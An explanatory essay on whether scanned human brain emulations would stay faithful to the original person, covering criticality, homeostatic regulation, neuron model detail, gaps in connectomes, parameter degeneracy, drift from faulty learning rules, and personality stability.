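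How much the brain magnifies copying errors depends heavily on m. At the 0.72 implied by recordings from awake mice, each input spike leads to a total of about 3.6 spikes, and synapses that are 1% too strong raise this total by less than 3%. At m = 0.9999, the total is 10,000 spikes, and the same 1% error makes activity keep growing.

A brain may benefit from this sensitivity. *25 years of criticality in neuroscience* (2019) suggests that a network slightly below criticality can adapt quickly to a new task, because small changes in its parameters have large effects. An emulation would then also have to accurately reproduce the small changes a brain makes to adapt.

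### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation puts no upper limit on activity, but real neurons need a moment to recover after each spike, so an emulation with m above 1 would settle at a high level of activity, perhaps resembling a seizure.

It also treats the balance of excitation and inhibition as a single number, which can hide an even greater sensitivity. Suppose a spike causes 3 further spikes through excitatory connections and prevents 2.02 through inhibitory ones, for a net m of 0.98. If the excitatory synapses alone are 1% too strong, m becomes 3.03 − 2.02 = 1.01, which is above the critical point.

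But m isn't fixed in a real brain. When activity stays high, synapses run short of vesicles and take seconds to replenish them, so each spike has less effect. Suppose this lowers m by 0.02 when activity stays at twice its usual level, and by proportionately less for smaller rises. Synapses that are 1% too strong then raise activity by about 27%, compared with 96% in the simple model. Even synapses that are 3% too strong only double it. The 0.02 is made up, but the example shows how modest feedback can prevent runaway activity.

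### Copying the regulator

Living brains have the same problem as an emulation. Cells constantly replace their proteins, and experience changes the synapses, yet most brains don't fall silent or have seizures, because homeostatic processes detect when activity is too high or too low and correct it. An emulation could include these processes and let them set the overall strength of its synapses, so the scan would not have to measure it to within 0.2%.

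One of these processes is synaptic scaling, in which a neuron that has been too quiet strengthens its excitatory synapses and one that has been too active weakens them. *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* reports that this takes hours to days in rodents. Researchers often study such regulation by closing one of an animal's eyes. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* describes one such experiment, by Hengen and others on young rats, in which average firing in the visual cortex fell sharply and then returned to its earlier level.

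Criticality seems to recover too. Zhengyu Ma, Hengen and others reported in 2019 that closing an eye disrupted the power laws in the visual cortex, and that these returned over about a day (as recounted by Sipling and colleagues). This is some of the best evidence that the brain actively regulates its distance from criticality. But Sipling and colleagues note that the same delay would occur if closing the eye had disturbed the slow resources in their theory and these needed time to settle.

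Some adjustment is much faster. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* reports an experiment in which turtle brains, kept alive with the eyes attached, were shown a movie after a period of darkness. The visual cortex first responded strongly, in a state far from criticality, and then moved close to criticality while the movie was still playing.

Regulation may also depend on sleep. *Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation* reports that the branching parameter drifted from near 1 to above it in people whose brains were scanned seven times during 36 hours awake. In a simple model, gradually weakening inhibition was enough to produce a similar drift. An emulation that never slept might drift in the same way unless its designers found a substitute for sleep.

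Copying the regulator requires getting its target level of activity right, because homeostasis will otherwise hold the emulation at the wrong level. A frozen-weights emulation can't use synaptic scaling, because its synapses don't undergo lasting changes. Scaling also takes hours, so it can't stop activity that grows tenfold every second. If the emulation is learning in the meantime, the abnormal activity could leave lasting changes in its synapses.

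Modellers could reduce that last risk by turning learning off at first and adjusting a few overall strengths until the activity matched recordings from the living brain. They could then turn on the slower regulation. At a thousand times real time, simulating a day of this regulation would take less than a minute and a half.

### The level of activity and the person

Restoring the level of activity doesn't necessarily restore what the neurons do. Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015), in *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, followed individual neurons in adult mice that had lost an eye. Only some of the excitatory neurons recovered their activity, and the inhibitory neurons didn't recover. Brown and McGee (2023), in *Monocular deprivation during the critical period alters neuronal tuning*, found that closing one eye in young mice changed what many neurons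 responded to. For instance, in neurons that responded to both eyes, the line angle preferred through one eye matched the angle preferred through the other less closely.

Some of those changes are useful adaptations to seeing with one eye, so they aren't simply failures of regulation. But they show that a brain can regulate its activity without returning to how it worked before.

Shew also points out that a brain has thousands of parameters, and that a great many combinations of them are equally critical. That makes the critical state easier for an emulation to reach, but reaching it is little evidence of whose brain is being emulated, because two people with very different characters could both have an m of 0.98.

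Synaptic scaling can even preserve the errors that matter most. Suppose a neuron involved in decisions about risk gets 100 units of input when a reward is in view and another 100 when there is danger. If the emulation makes the reward synapses 10% too strong, the inputs are 110 and 100. If the neuron then scales all its synapses down until the total is 200 again, the inputs become about 105 and 95, and the reward input is still 10% stronger than the danger input. Keeping these ratios is useful in a living brain, because they hold much of what the animal has learned. In the emulation, it also keeps the bias towards risk, because the neuron can detect that it is firing too much but has no record of the original ratio.

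## How much biological detail the model needs

Homeostasis can restore a neuron's overall activity but not the ratios between its synapses, so an emulation has to get those ratios from the scan. The other data it needs from the scan depend on how it represents each neuron. Neuron models range from those with no internal parts to those that simulate every molecule. More detailed models reproduce more of what a living neuron does, but they require many more measurements.

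### Point neurons

A point neuron has a single voltage, V, for the whole cell. In the most common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the voltage follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R I(t),

where V₀ is the resting voltage, I(t) is the total current from the neuron's synapses and R is how strongly the voltage responds to current. The time constant τ, usually 10 to 30 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets the voltage. Each neuron needs only about five numbers, and each connection needs a strength and a delay.

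Networks of point neurons can produce balanced, irregular firing, as well as chaos and avalanches. Point neurons also predict a living neuron's spikes fairly well when an experimenter injects a varying current directly into the cell body. But this is easier than predicting its spikes in the brain, where input arrives at thousands of synapses spread over the dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of a neuron's input. A point neuron model places all these synapses at a single point.

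### Branches and ion channels

A compartment model divides a neuron into many short sections. Each section has its own voltage and ion channels, and the model calculates how current flows between neighbouring sections.

The position of a synapse matters in such a model, largely because of a protein called the NMDA receptor, which sits at many excitatory synapses. The receptor passes much current only if transmitter has bound to it and the voltage around it is already raised. If ten neighbouring synapses on one branch are active together, each helps open the others' receptors, so their combined effect can be much larger than that of ten synapses scattered over the neuron. A point neuron would respond to both patterns in the same way.

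David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much complexity this adds in a 2021 paper, which is the first chapter of Beniaguev's thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). They fed random spikes into synapses all over the dendrites of a compartment model of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of rat cortex, for more than 200 hours of simulated time. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output to the nearest millisecond. Imitating the detailed neuron took a network with five to eight layers, while a point neuron took only one hidden unit. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the detailed model and adjusted the input to keep it firing at the same rate, a single hidden layer was enough.

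The number of layers needed to imitate a neuron depends partly on the kind of network used, so needing many layers doesn't show that a neuron is as complicated as a deep network. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same simulated cell with a model designed to resemble a neuron. The model has internal memories that fade at different speeds, and it combines its inputs nonlinearly.

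They scored each imitator by the probability that it rated a spike more likely in a millisecond when the detailed neuron fired than in one when it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect imitator scores 1. Beniaguev and colleagues had counted 0.991 as good enough.

| Imitator | Adjustable numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Point neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| Spieler and colleagues' model, with branches | 5,329 | 0.992 |
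| Spieler and colleagues' model, without branches | about 53,000 | 0.992 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | about 266,000 | 0.991 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' deep network | about 10 million | 0.991 |

The model with branches needs only about four times as many parameters as the point neuron. It does better because it has 15 memories instead of one, and because each branch adds up neighbouring inputs before the model combines the branches. Spieler and colleagues found that it worked well only if the inputs on each branch were neighbours on the dendrite. This is encouraging for emulation, because a scan shows where each synapse is.

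The scores need careful interpretation because nearly every millisecond contains no spike. A model with false alarms in only 0.2% of those milliseconds would add two spikes a second, and many cortical neurons fire no more often than that. Some of those false alarms would be real spikes predicted slightly early or late. The point neuron's score of 0.912 may also be too low, because Spieler and colleagues suspect that their fitted version never reached its threshold.

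A larger limitation is that the target neuron was a simulation that received random input spread evenly over its dendrites. If living brains send related inputs to the same branch, point neurons will be less accurate than these tests suggest. Human neurons may also be harder to simplify. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of a given size imitate models of human neurons less accurately than models of rat neurons, because human dendrites are larger and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage.

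To build a compartment model directly, researchers need the neuron's shape, the position of every synapse and the density of each kind of ion channel along every branch. A scan of the wiring provides the shape and the positions. Researchers might estimate the channel densities from the neuron's type, since Beniaguev puts the number of types in an animal's brain at only several hundred. But he also cites an experiment in which activity changed the potassium channels in a single dendritic branch. If such changes store some of what a person has learned, a model that used the average for each type would lose it.

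### Molecular models

A molecular model represents the chemistry inside the neuron, such as calcium flowing in, enzymes switching one another on and off, and receptors moving into and out of a synapse. Some versions track concentrations and others track individual molecules. These models can show how a drug that blocks an enzyme affects the cell, or how a burst of activity leads to a lasting change in a synapse. Building one requires knowing the amounts of many kinds of molecules and the speeds of their reactions, most of which nobody has measured in living human neurons.

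An emulation need not run at this level to benefit from it. Modellers could simulate one synapse in molecular detail, find a simple rule that gives nearly the same results, and use only that rule in the emulation. This shortcut relies on scale separation, as does a similar one by Beniaguev and colleagues at the next coarser level of detail, where their deep network imitated a compartment model and ran several orders of magnitude faster.

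But this kind of shortcut can fail when the chemistry changes. The numbers inside Spieler and colleagues' model don't correspond to particular biological parts, so it can't predict what happens when a drug blocks half the NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed those receptors, they had to train a new network. An emulation built from such models would need a different version of each neuron for every chemical state the brain can enter, or a model that takes the chemical state as an input.

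### Where the ladder could stop

Nobody yet knows how much biological detail an emulation needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues call this one of the field's central unresolved questions. A model with small errors in single neurons might still be accurate for the brain as a whole, because independent errors tend to average out. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 67,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex on brief recordings of responses to moving stripes. The model was simple enough to train on a single graphics chip in about six and a half hours, yet its results carried over to new contrasts and to natural scenes.

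Success like this is hard to interpret, because training can adjust the synapses to compensate for details missing from the model's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with small animals, and recording, mapping and chemically labelling each animal's brain. Researchers could then remove one kind of detail at a time from the model and see when its predictions fail.

A copy that has to keep a person's judgement would most plausibly need an intermediate level of biological detail. Simplified neurons with a few branches seem to capture most of what a real neuron does with its inputs over a fraction of a second. The model would also need explicit settings for the main neuromodulators, because those change how people react to threat, reward and fatigue.

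### What a connectome leaves out

A connectome counts synapses and sometimes records whether they are excitatory or inhibitory. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, an essay on a craze for connecting a fly's wiring map to video games, Mineault (2026) calls this "a partial, but important set of constraints" on a simulation. *Connectomes*, a review of the field by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), lists much that connectomes lack.

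Some of the biological detail is visible in the tissue with the right microscope. Electron microscopy shows shapes in great detail but very little chemistry. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel, also shows labelled proteins and can now resolve features about 20 nanometres across.

| Missing from a wiring map | What it affects | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
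| Synaptic strength | How far one spike moves the receiving neuron | An estimate from synapse size | Size, plus labelled receptors |
| Synaptic delay | Which inputs arrive together | An estimate from the axon's length and thickness | The same estimate |
| Receptor types | Whether a synapse excites or inhibits, and how fast | A rough guess from appearance | Labelled types |
| Ion channels | How the neuron turns input into spikes | Nothing useful | Labelled types |
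| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Alertness, mood and learning | Some storage packets, but rarely their contents | Which cells make them and which have receptors for them |
| Electrical (gap) junctions | Current passing directly between neurons | Visible only at very fine resolution | Labelled junction proteins |
| Signals outside synapses | Slow effects on many neurons at once | Nothing useful | Only the receptors |
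| Glia | Clearing up transmitter and adjusting synapses | Shapes and positions | Shapes, and some clues to their condition |

Labelling is less complete than the table may imply. Each protein needs its own label, and it is easier to show that a protein is present than to count its copies. Both methods are also used on dead tissue, so neither can show how much dopamine was normally circulating when the brain was alive. That may not matter much if the emulation can regulate its own dopamine, but then its modellers need to know the rules for releasing and removing it.

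### Inferring strength from size

Synaptic strength is probably the most valuable thing researchers could infer from structure. Holler and colleagues tested this inference in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021). In slices of mouse cortex, they measured how strongly one pyramidal neuron drove another, then examined every possible contact between the two cells under light and electron microscopes. Strength increased in proportion to synapse size.

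This is a big improvement on counting synapses. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes earlier recordings in rat cortex in which one neuron's response to another varied 20-fold between pairs and had little to do with the number of synapses. Beniaguev cites evidence that about 90% of the excitatory synapses onto a cortical neuron have almost no effect at its cell body. In a model that gave every synapse the same strength, these synapses would therefore outweigh the few that matter.

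The result covers only one kind of connection, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* is right that the relation between synapse size and strength is unknown for most cell types. The slope of that relation, or how much strength goes with a given size, matters most. If inhibitory synapses have a different slope and modellers use the one for pyramidal neurons, all the inhibition in the emulation will be too strong or too weak. A slope measured in slices may also be wrong for living brains, where Nolte and colleagues estimate that similar synapses release transmitter about a fifth as often as in slices.

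Holler and colleagues also found that synapses have at least 2.7 release sites on average, which makes their output less noisy than if they had only one. If each site releases transmitter half the time, the standard deviation of a synapse's output from spike to spike is 100% of its average with one site and about 61% with 2.7. An emulation that modeled only one site per synapse could therefore have the right average strengths and still be too random.

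### Many settings, one rhythm

If modellers can't get a parameter's value from the scan, they can adjust it until the model's activity matches a recording. But many different sets of values often match equally well, which biologists call degeneracy.

The classic example is a group of about 30 neurons that controls a crab's or lobster's stomach, producing steady rhythms that grind and filter food. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of one of these neurons' circuits, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the neurons. Versions with very different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. Living crabs with similar rhythms can also differ severalfold in the amounts of particular ion channels.

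The differences show up when conditions change. Marder's laboratory warmed the crab circuit and found that its rhythm sped up but kept the same pattern between about 7 and 23 °C. At higher temperatures the rhythm broke down, and circuits that had looked alike in the cold failed at different temperatures and in different ways. Drugs and neuromodulators can also reveal hidden differences. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) notes that neurons that behave alike on their own can respond unpredictably and very differently to the same change in their settings.

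A simple example, with made-up numbers, shows how this happens. Two neurons each have 10 units of open potassium channels, which pull the voltage towards −90 millivolts, and 2.5 units of open sodium channels, which pull it towards +60. The voltage settles at the weighted average,

(10 × −90 + 2.5 × 60) / 12.5 = −60 millivolts.

Now suppose the potassium channels come in two types, X and Y, which work identically. One neuron has 8 units of X and 2 of Y, and the other has 2 of X and 8 of Y. No one could tell them apart by recording their normal activity. If a drug blocks type X, the first neuron's voltage jumps to about −7 millivolts, far past the usual threshold for firing, while the second neuron's voltage rises only to about −54.

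Designers can hold an emulation's simulated temperature constant, but they can't leave out neuromodulators if it is to resemble a person. Neuromodulators often act on particular ion channels. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025) points out that the settings changed by neuromodulators and medicines are among those that spikes don't determine. An emulation could therefore match the original person when calm but react quite differently to fear.

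Degeneracy also makes some of the modellers' work easier. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* describes models as "sloppy" if their behaviour depends strongly on only a few combinations of settings. In the example, the total amount of potassium current matters a great deal, but the split between X and Y doesn't matter until the drug is present. Modellers can ignore the split if they care only about normal conditions, but not if they want the copy to behave like the original in an emergency, and they may not know in advance which settings matter in which emergencies.

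### How far wiring and a few recordings can go

Knowing the wiring removes much of the ambiguity. A model of the fly's 140,000 neurons has nearly 20 billion possible connections to fit if the wiring is unknown. If the wiring is known and each neuron has two unknown settings, the model has only 280,000 numbers to fit.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many recordings it takes to find those remaining numbers. A simulated network, the teacher, stood in for a brain. A second network, the student, had the teacher's wiring but not its settings for individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it could predict the rest. Some teachers used real wiring, either from a circuit that controls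 movement in fly larvae or from the circuit that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

In a talk, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran explains that wiring alone was often not enough to predict a network's activity. When the student network was also given recordings from a small number of neurons, it predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance, but a student that wasn't given the wiring did not. The theory also shows which neurons are most worth recording. Another way to narrow the possibilities is to require the model to perform the circuit's known task, as Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*.

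The number of neurons the student needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not the network's size. Dimensionality is roughly the number of patterns that vary independently. The activity of a hundred neurons has one dimension if they always rise and fall together, and three if they form three groups that vary separately.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* estimates that neural activity has about 30 dimensions in the worm, hundreds in the larval zebrafish and, by extrapolation, between 10,000 and a million in the mouse. If researchers needed to record about as many neurons as there are dimensions, they would have to record about a tenth of the worm's neurons but at most about 1.5% of the mouse's. They can already record from around a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, though usually too slowly to see individual spikes. The estimate of dimensions for the mouse is very uncertain.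 *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* reports at least hundreds of dimensions in local circuits of mouse cortex, using a measure that gives more weight to the strongest patterns.

The task would probably be harder for a human brain than these results suggest. The student was the same kind of model as its teacher and differed only in a few settings per neuron. A real neuron has many more settings, and any model of it leaves something out. The recordings would also have to come from the person whose brain is later scanned. Researchers can currently record single neurons in people only in clinical settings and from very small parts of the brain.

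Dimensionality also reflects only the patterns that appeared during recording, and fear or exhaustion may produce others. To tell the two neurons in the potassium example apart, researchers would need to label channels X and Y in the tissue, or record while something was acting on one of the channels. Before the scan, they could record a consenting volunteer who was frightened, short of sleep or slightly drunk, but they could not record the volunteer living as software.

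## Whether errors in learning build up over days and years

A scan records a brain as it was on one day. After that, the emulation's experiences change its synapses according to update rules the modellers have written. If those rules are slightly wrong, a copy that was faithful at first could gradually become a different person.

### From a fraction of a second to years

Update rules describe lasting changes, while forward dynamics, the moment-to-moment responses of neurons, can include brief changes that undo themselves. For example, a synapse that has just fired several times may run short of vesicles, which weakens its next response, or have calcium left over, which strengthens it.

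A synapse often begins a lasting increase in strength when neurotransmitter reaches it while the receiving neuron is already active. NMDA receptors then let calcium in. A large, brief rise in calcium switches on enzymes that add receptors to the synapse, so later spikes have more effect. A smaller, longer rise can cause the synapse to lose receptors. To keep a change for more than a few hours, the neuron usually has to switch on genes and make new proteins.

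| Process | Typical timescale | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term change in a synapse | up to several seconds | makes the next few spikes more or less effective |
| Lasting strengthening and weakening | minutes to hours | stores recent experience |
| Gene expression and new proteins | hours to days | makes some of those changes durable |
| Growth and pruning of synapses | days to weeks | alters the wiring itself |

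Sleep affects several of these processes. Crowley, Alderman and colleagues (2024) describe the main theories in *A systematic and meta-analytic review of the impact of sleep restriction*. One is that the hippocampus replays recent events during deep sleep until the cortex can store them without its help. Another is that synapses get stronger on average during the day, and deep sleep weakens them again so the brain can keep learning. If the second theory is right, an emulation without the nightly weakening would end each day with slightly stronger synapses than it should have.

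### A copy that cannot learn

Most brain models avoid this problem by leaving out lasting change. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that an emulation built this way, with frozen weights, might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not longer.

The patient Henry Molaison gives some idea of what a frozen-weights emulation would be like. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could still hold a conversation, because continuing neural activity can keep the last few sentences in mind, but he forgot it soon after his attention moved elsewhere. The emulation would be worse off, because it couldn't learn even the skills that Molaison still could, such as tracing a shape while watching his hand in a mirror.

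Freezing does have one safety advantage, since a copy with no update rules can't be corrupted by errors in them. Its operators could give it short tasks, restore its saved state after each one, and pass written notes from one session to the next. But Salamon hoped for emulated researchers who would work on AI safety for thousands of subjective years. A researcher who had to reread every earlier result in each session and never got better at the subject could do little of that work.

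### Measuring synapses without destroying them

To find the update rules, researchers need to know how each type of neuron in a given state changes after a given experience. The microscopes that show synapses in full detail work only on dead tissue, so they can show a synapse before an experience or after it, but not both. Light microscopes can follow some synapses in living mice for weeks, but they show less detail and few of the molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues find that even the longest recordings of neural activity cover less than a hundredth of an animal's life.

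The memo describes three ways around this. Researchers could try to infer the rules from measurements of whole brain regions, but each measurement averages over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules would fit the data. They could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in known ways and preserve them at different moments, though each neuron would provide only one data point. Or they could simulate the chemistry. One simulation cited in the memo took about 2,400 hours of processor time to model ten seconds of activity by about 1,000 molecules in the receiving side of a single synapse.

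Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to find the update rules for the brain's neurons. According to an appendix to the memo, which its author says was mostly written by the AI model Claude, researchers worked out the classic rule relating spike timing to synaptic change from around a hundred recordings. But that rule covers one type of synapse under laboratory conditions. Nobody has tried to find the complete update rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has hundreds of types.

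### The comparison with a chronic drug

The memo argues that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would still be coherent but would diverge from the original as if it had been taking a drug for a long time. People would recognise it, but its learning, emotions and personality would have changed. The memo's examples are antidepressants, benzodiazepines, a common gene variant and lack of sleep, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

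Researchers often report such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Antidepressants provide the best evidence of a change in personality. In 2009 Tony Tang and others reported a trial in 240 adults with depression. They compared patients who took paroxetine with patients on a placebo whose depression had improved equally. The paroxetine group reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. The ratios are large partly because the placebo group changed so little. The patients described their own personalities, and the trial doesn't show that the drug made anyone less honest or less kind.

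Benzodiazepines are sedatives that strengthen inhibition between neurons. Someone who takes one before a medical procedure may talk to the staff throughout and remember none of it the next day, yet keep all their older memories. In 2004 Melinda Barker and others pooled 13 studies of long-term users, who scored about 0.74 standard deviations below non-users on cognitive tests. The studies didn't randomly assign people to take the drug, so the anxiety or insomnia that led to the prescription may explain part of the gap.

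The gene variant is the memo's weakest example. The COMT gene makes an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and one common variant reduces the enzyme's activity about fourfold, according to *Female-specific effects of the catechol-O-methyl transferase Val158Met gene polymorphism*. The memo states that this measurably affects cognitive style, but Barnett, Scoriels and Munafo (2008), in *Meta-analysis of the cognitive effects of the catechol O-methyl transferase gene Val108/158Met*, found no association with most of the abilities they examined. The difference in IQ was 0.06 standard deviations, or less than one point, and they saw signs that journals had favoured positive results. Brain scans show a much larger difference. *Neural substrates of pleiotropic action of genetic variation in COMT* (2010) reports a difference of 0.73 in prefrontal cortex activity, with one variant at an advantage in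 reasoning tasks and the other in emotional ones.

A fourfold difference in the activity of an important enzyme therefore has almost no effect on test scores, which suggests that brains can compensate for some large chemical differences. This is encouraging for emulation, but people with the variant have had it since conception. An emulation with the wrong enzyme activity would impose it on an adult brain that had developed with a different level.

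Sleep loss has a clearer effect, though the memo's claim that going without sleep "profoundly impairs" the storage of memories is exaggerated. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (Newbury, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies in which people missed at least one whole night. Missing the night after learning something reduced memory for it by 0.28 standard deviations, so the average sleepless person did about as well as someone at the 39th percentile of rested people. Missing the night before learning reduced memory by 0.62 standard deviations, to about the 27th percentile. Both sets of studies showed signs of publication bias, and most were too small to detect such effects reliably. Tiredness during the test may also explain some of the effect of missing sleep after learning, because that effect was smaller in people who had caught up on sleep. Crowley and colleagues found a similar effect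 of 0.29 when people slept for between three and six and a half hours, with no sign of publication bias.

None of the four examples isolates the effect of changing the update rules. Benzodiazepines change forward dynamics (how neurons respond from moment to moment), and this causes at least part of the memory loss. The memo considers forward dynamics more robust than update rules because people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But such injuries can also change people's character, and alcohol impairs judgement within minutes by altering forward dynamics. The comparison with drugs is a good guide to the symptoms a faulty emulation might have, but weak evidence that errors in update rules do more harm than other errors.

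The comparison may also be too optimistic, because the effects of a steady dose of a drug usually level off, whereas a faulty learning rule could add a little more error every day.

### Random and biased errors

Suppose that faulty learning changes the strength of a group of synapses by 0.1% a day. If the direction is random each day, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical error after n days is 0.1% × √n, or about 3.2% after 1,000 days. If every change is an increase, the synapses are twice as strong as they should be after 1,000 days, or 2.7 times as strong if the increases compound.

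Some process might pull the synapses back towards their proper strength. If it removes a fixed fraction k of the accumulated error each day, a constant daily bias of size b builds up only until the error reaches b/k, where the amount removed each day equals the amount added. If k is 1%, a bias of 0.1% a day levels off at an error of 10%. Random daily errors of the same size level off at about 0.7%.

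| Time lived by the copy | Random error | Constant bias | Random error with a 1% daily pull | Constant bias with a 1% daily pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 3% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 year | 1.9% | 37% | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 days | 3.2% | 100% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 10 years | 6.0% | 365% | 0.7% | 10% |

These rates are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. But a pull back towards normal greatly reduces how much a biased error builds up over ten years, even if the pull is too weak to notice from one day to the next.

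Random errors also do damage. They hardly change the average strength of the synapses, but each synapse drifts from the strength it had learned, and memories that depend on the exact pattern of strengths fade. Random errors would therefore mostly make a copy forgetful, while biased errors could make it bolder, colder or more suspicious.

A mistake in an update rule is likely to be biased, because the emulation applies the same equation at every synapse of a given type, every day. The memo suggests that people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in their update rules, so neuroscientists might need to work out the rules only once. That would save a lot of work, but any error would then push every emulated person in the same direction.

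### What might pull a copy back

Several things keep people's character steady. Someone who remembers turning down a bribe, and why, has a reason to turn down the next one. Habits get stronger with repetition. Friends and colleagues object when somebody becomes cruel or reckless, and most people care about their friends' and colleagues' opinions.

An emulation would inherit the person's memories and habits but maintain them with faulty update rules. Recalling a memory can make it changeable again for a while, so a biased rule might alter an important memory slightly each time the copy thought about it. Repetition strengthens whatever habits the copy has now, including any it formed because of the error.

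Other people's criticism doesn't depend on the copy's update rules, at least until the copy has to learn from it. But people give criticism at human speed, and a copy running a thousand times faster would live for nearly three years between daily conversations with a human friend. If it spent those years among other emulations with the same faulty rules, they might all change in the same way and notice nothing wrong.

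A stronger method would be to restore the copy from its saved state. If the operators did this every 30 days, the constant bias in the example could never exceed 3%, but the copy would lose a month of memories each time. They could also leave the copy running and give it the same dilemmas as a fresh copy made from the original scan. A difference in their answers would show that the older copy had changed, but not whether it had been damaged or had learned something.

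### Neurons that change roles while behaviour stays the same

Living brains can keep performing a learned task even as many of their neurons change what they respond to. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analysed neural recordings from mice that had learned to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality and turn left or right for a reward. Many neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps guide movement, fired at particular places in the maze. Within two weeks, 60% of the neurons with a strong preference for a place had changed the place they responded to, and within 30 days 80% had. Neuroscientists call this change representational drift. The mice still ran the maze as well as before.

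Behavior can stay stable while neural activity changes because many patterns of activity can do the same job. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows this in simple artificial networks, whose internal activity can drift far without changing their output at all. Other parts of the system still have to adjust as the activity changes. Rule and colleagues fitted a formula to estimate a mouse's position from its neural activity on one day, and found that its errors grew on later days. The formula stayed accurate if they adjusted its weights by about 12–25% per session, which real synapses could plausibly do. A simple learning rule that gave each synapse information about recent errors could make such adjustments.

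Drift is also not completely random. A single formula fitted to all the days together worked better than it would have if the neurons had changed at random. *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) found that the relations between a population's responses to different stimuli changed by about the same amount however many days apart the recordings were. A pull back towards normal would produce this pattern.

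Drift also varies between brain areas. It is greatest in the hippocampus and usually small in sensory and motor areas, according to *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025). In monkeys, some neurons that respond to faces keep their preferences for months. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* reports only slow drift over a week in the mouse's medial prefrontal cortex. The effect of experience also differs between areas. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* cites work in which smelling an odour every day halved the drift in responses to it, and other work in which experience made neurons in the hippocampus less stable. Some apparent drift may come from behaviour, since *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* links part of it to changes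 in how animals take in a familiar stimulus.

An emulation's neurons needn't keep the roles they had at the time of the scan, because the original brain's neurons wouldn't have kept them either. But the brain needs good update rules to cope with this drift, so an emulation would need them too. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that the constant replacement of synapses would make a brain forget what it had learned if nothing else maintained that learning. An emulation that reproduced this turnover but not the maintenance would be worse than one whose synapses were frozen.

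The pattern of drift could matter as well as the amount. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that neurons in mice often keep their role for a while and then jump to a new one. In their simulations, an idealised reader of the neurons' activity could follow these jumps without being told the right answer, because a big change in one neuron stands out from the noise. Small changes spread over all the neurons were harder to follow. An emulation with the right total amount of drift could therefore still fail to follow its own signals if that drift were spread differently across its neurons.

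Researchers could also use drift to test update rules in animals. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) found that the learning rule affects how activity drifts in artificial networks. Researchers could record an animal for some weeks and later check whether its emulation drifts at a similar rate in the same areas.

None of these experiments followed anything like a person's values. They lasted for days or weeks and mostly used mazes, pictures and smells. A mouse that loses track of its position in a maze misses its reward and can correct itself, but a person who slowly becomes more callous may get no such signal and may even be rewarded.

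### How much change to allow

Adults change too, so a copy that stayed exactly the same for ten years would not be faithful. In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 long-term studies of personality to measure how well people kept their rank relative to others over about seven years. The correlation between earlier and later rankings, which would be 1 if nobody changed places, rose from 0.54 in the college years to 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 70. Studies of basic values, such as how much people care about security or helping others, also find considerable stability over several years.

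A correlation of 0.74 implies that people's scores typically change by √(2 × (1 − 0.74)), or about 0.72 standard deviations. Some of that change is noise in the questionnaires. If scores on a questionnaire taken two weeks apart correlate at 0.85, noise alone would produce differences of about 0.55, which leaves about 0.47 for real change over the seven years. If each year's change were independent of the others, that would be roughly 0.18 standard deviations a year.

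Testing emulations with correlations alone would be a mistake. If every emulated person became more ruthless by the same large amount, their ranking would not change and the correlation would still be 1. Testers would also have to check whether the emulations' average had shifted in a way that is unusual for people of the same age.

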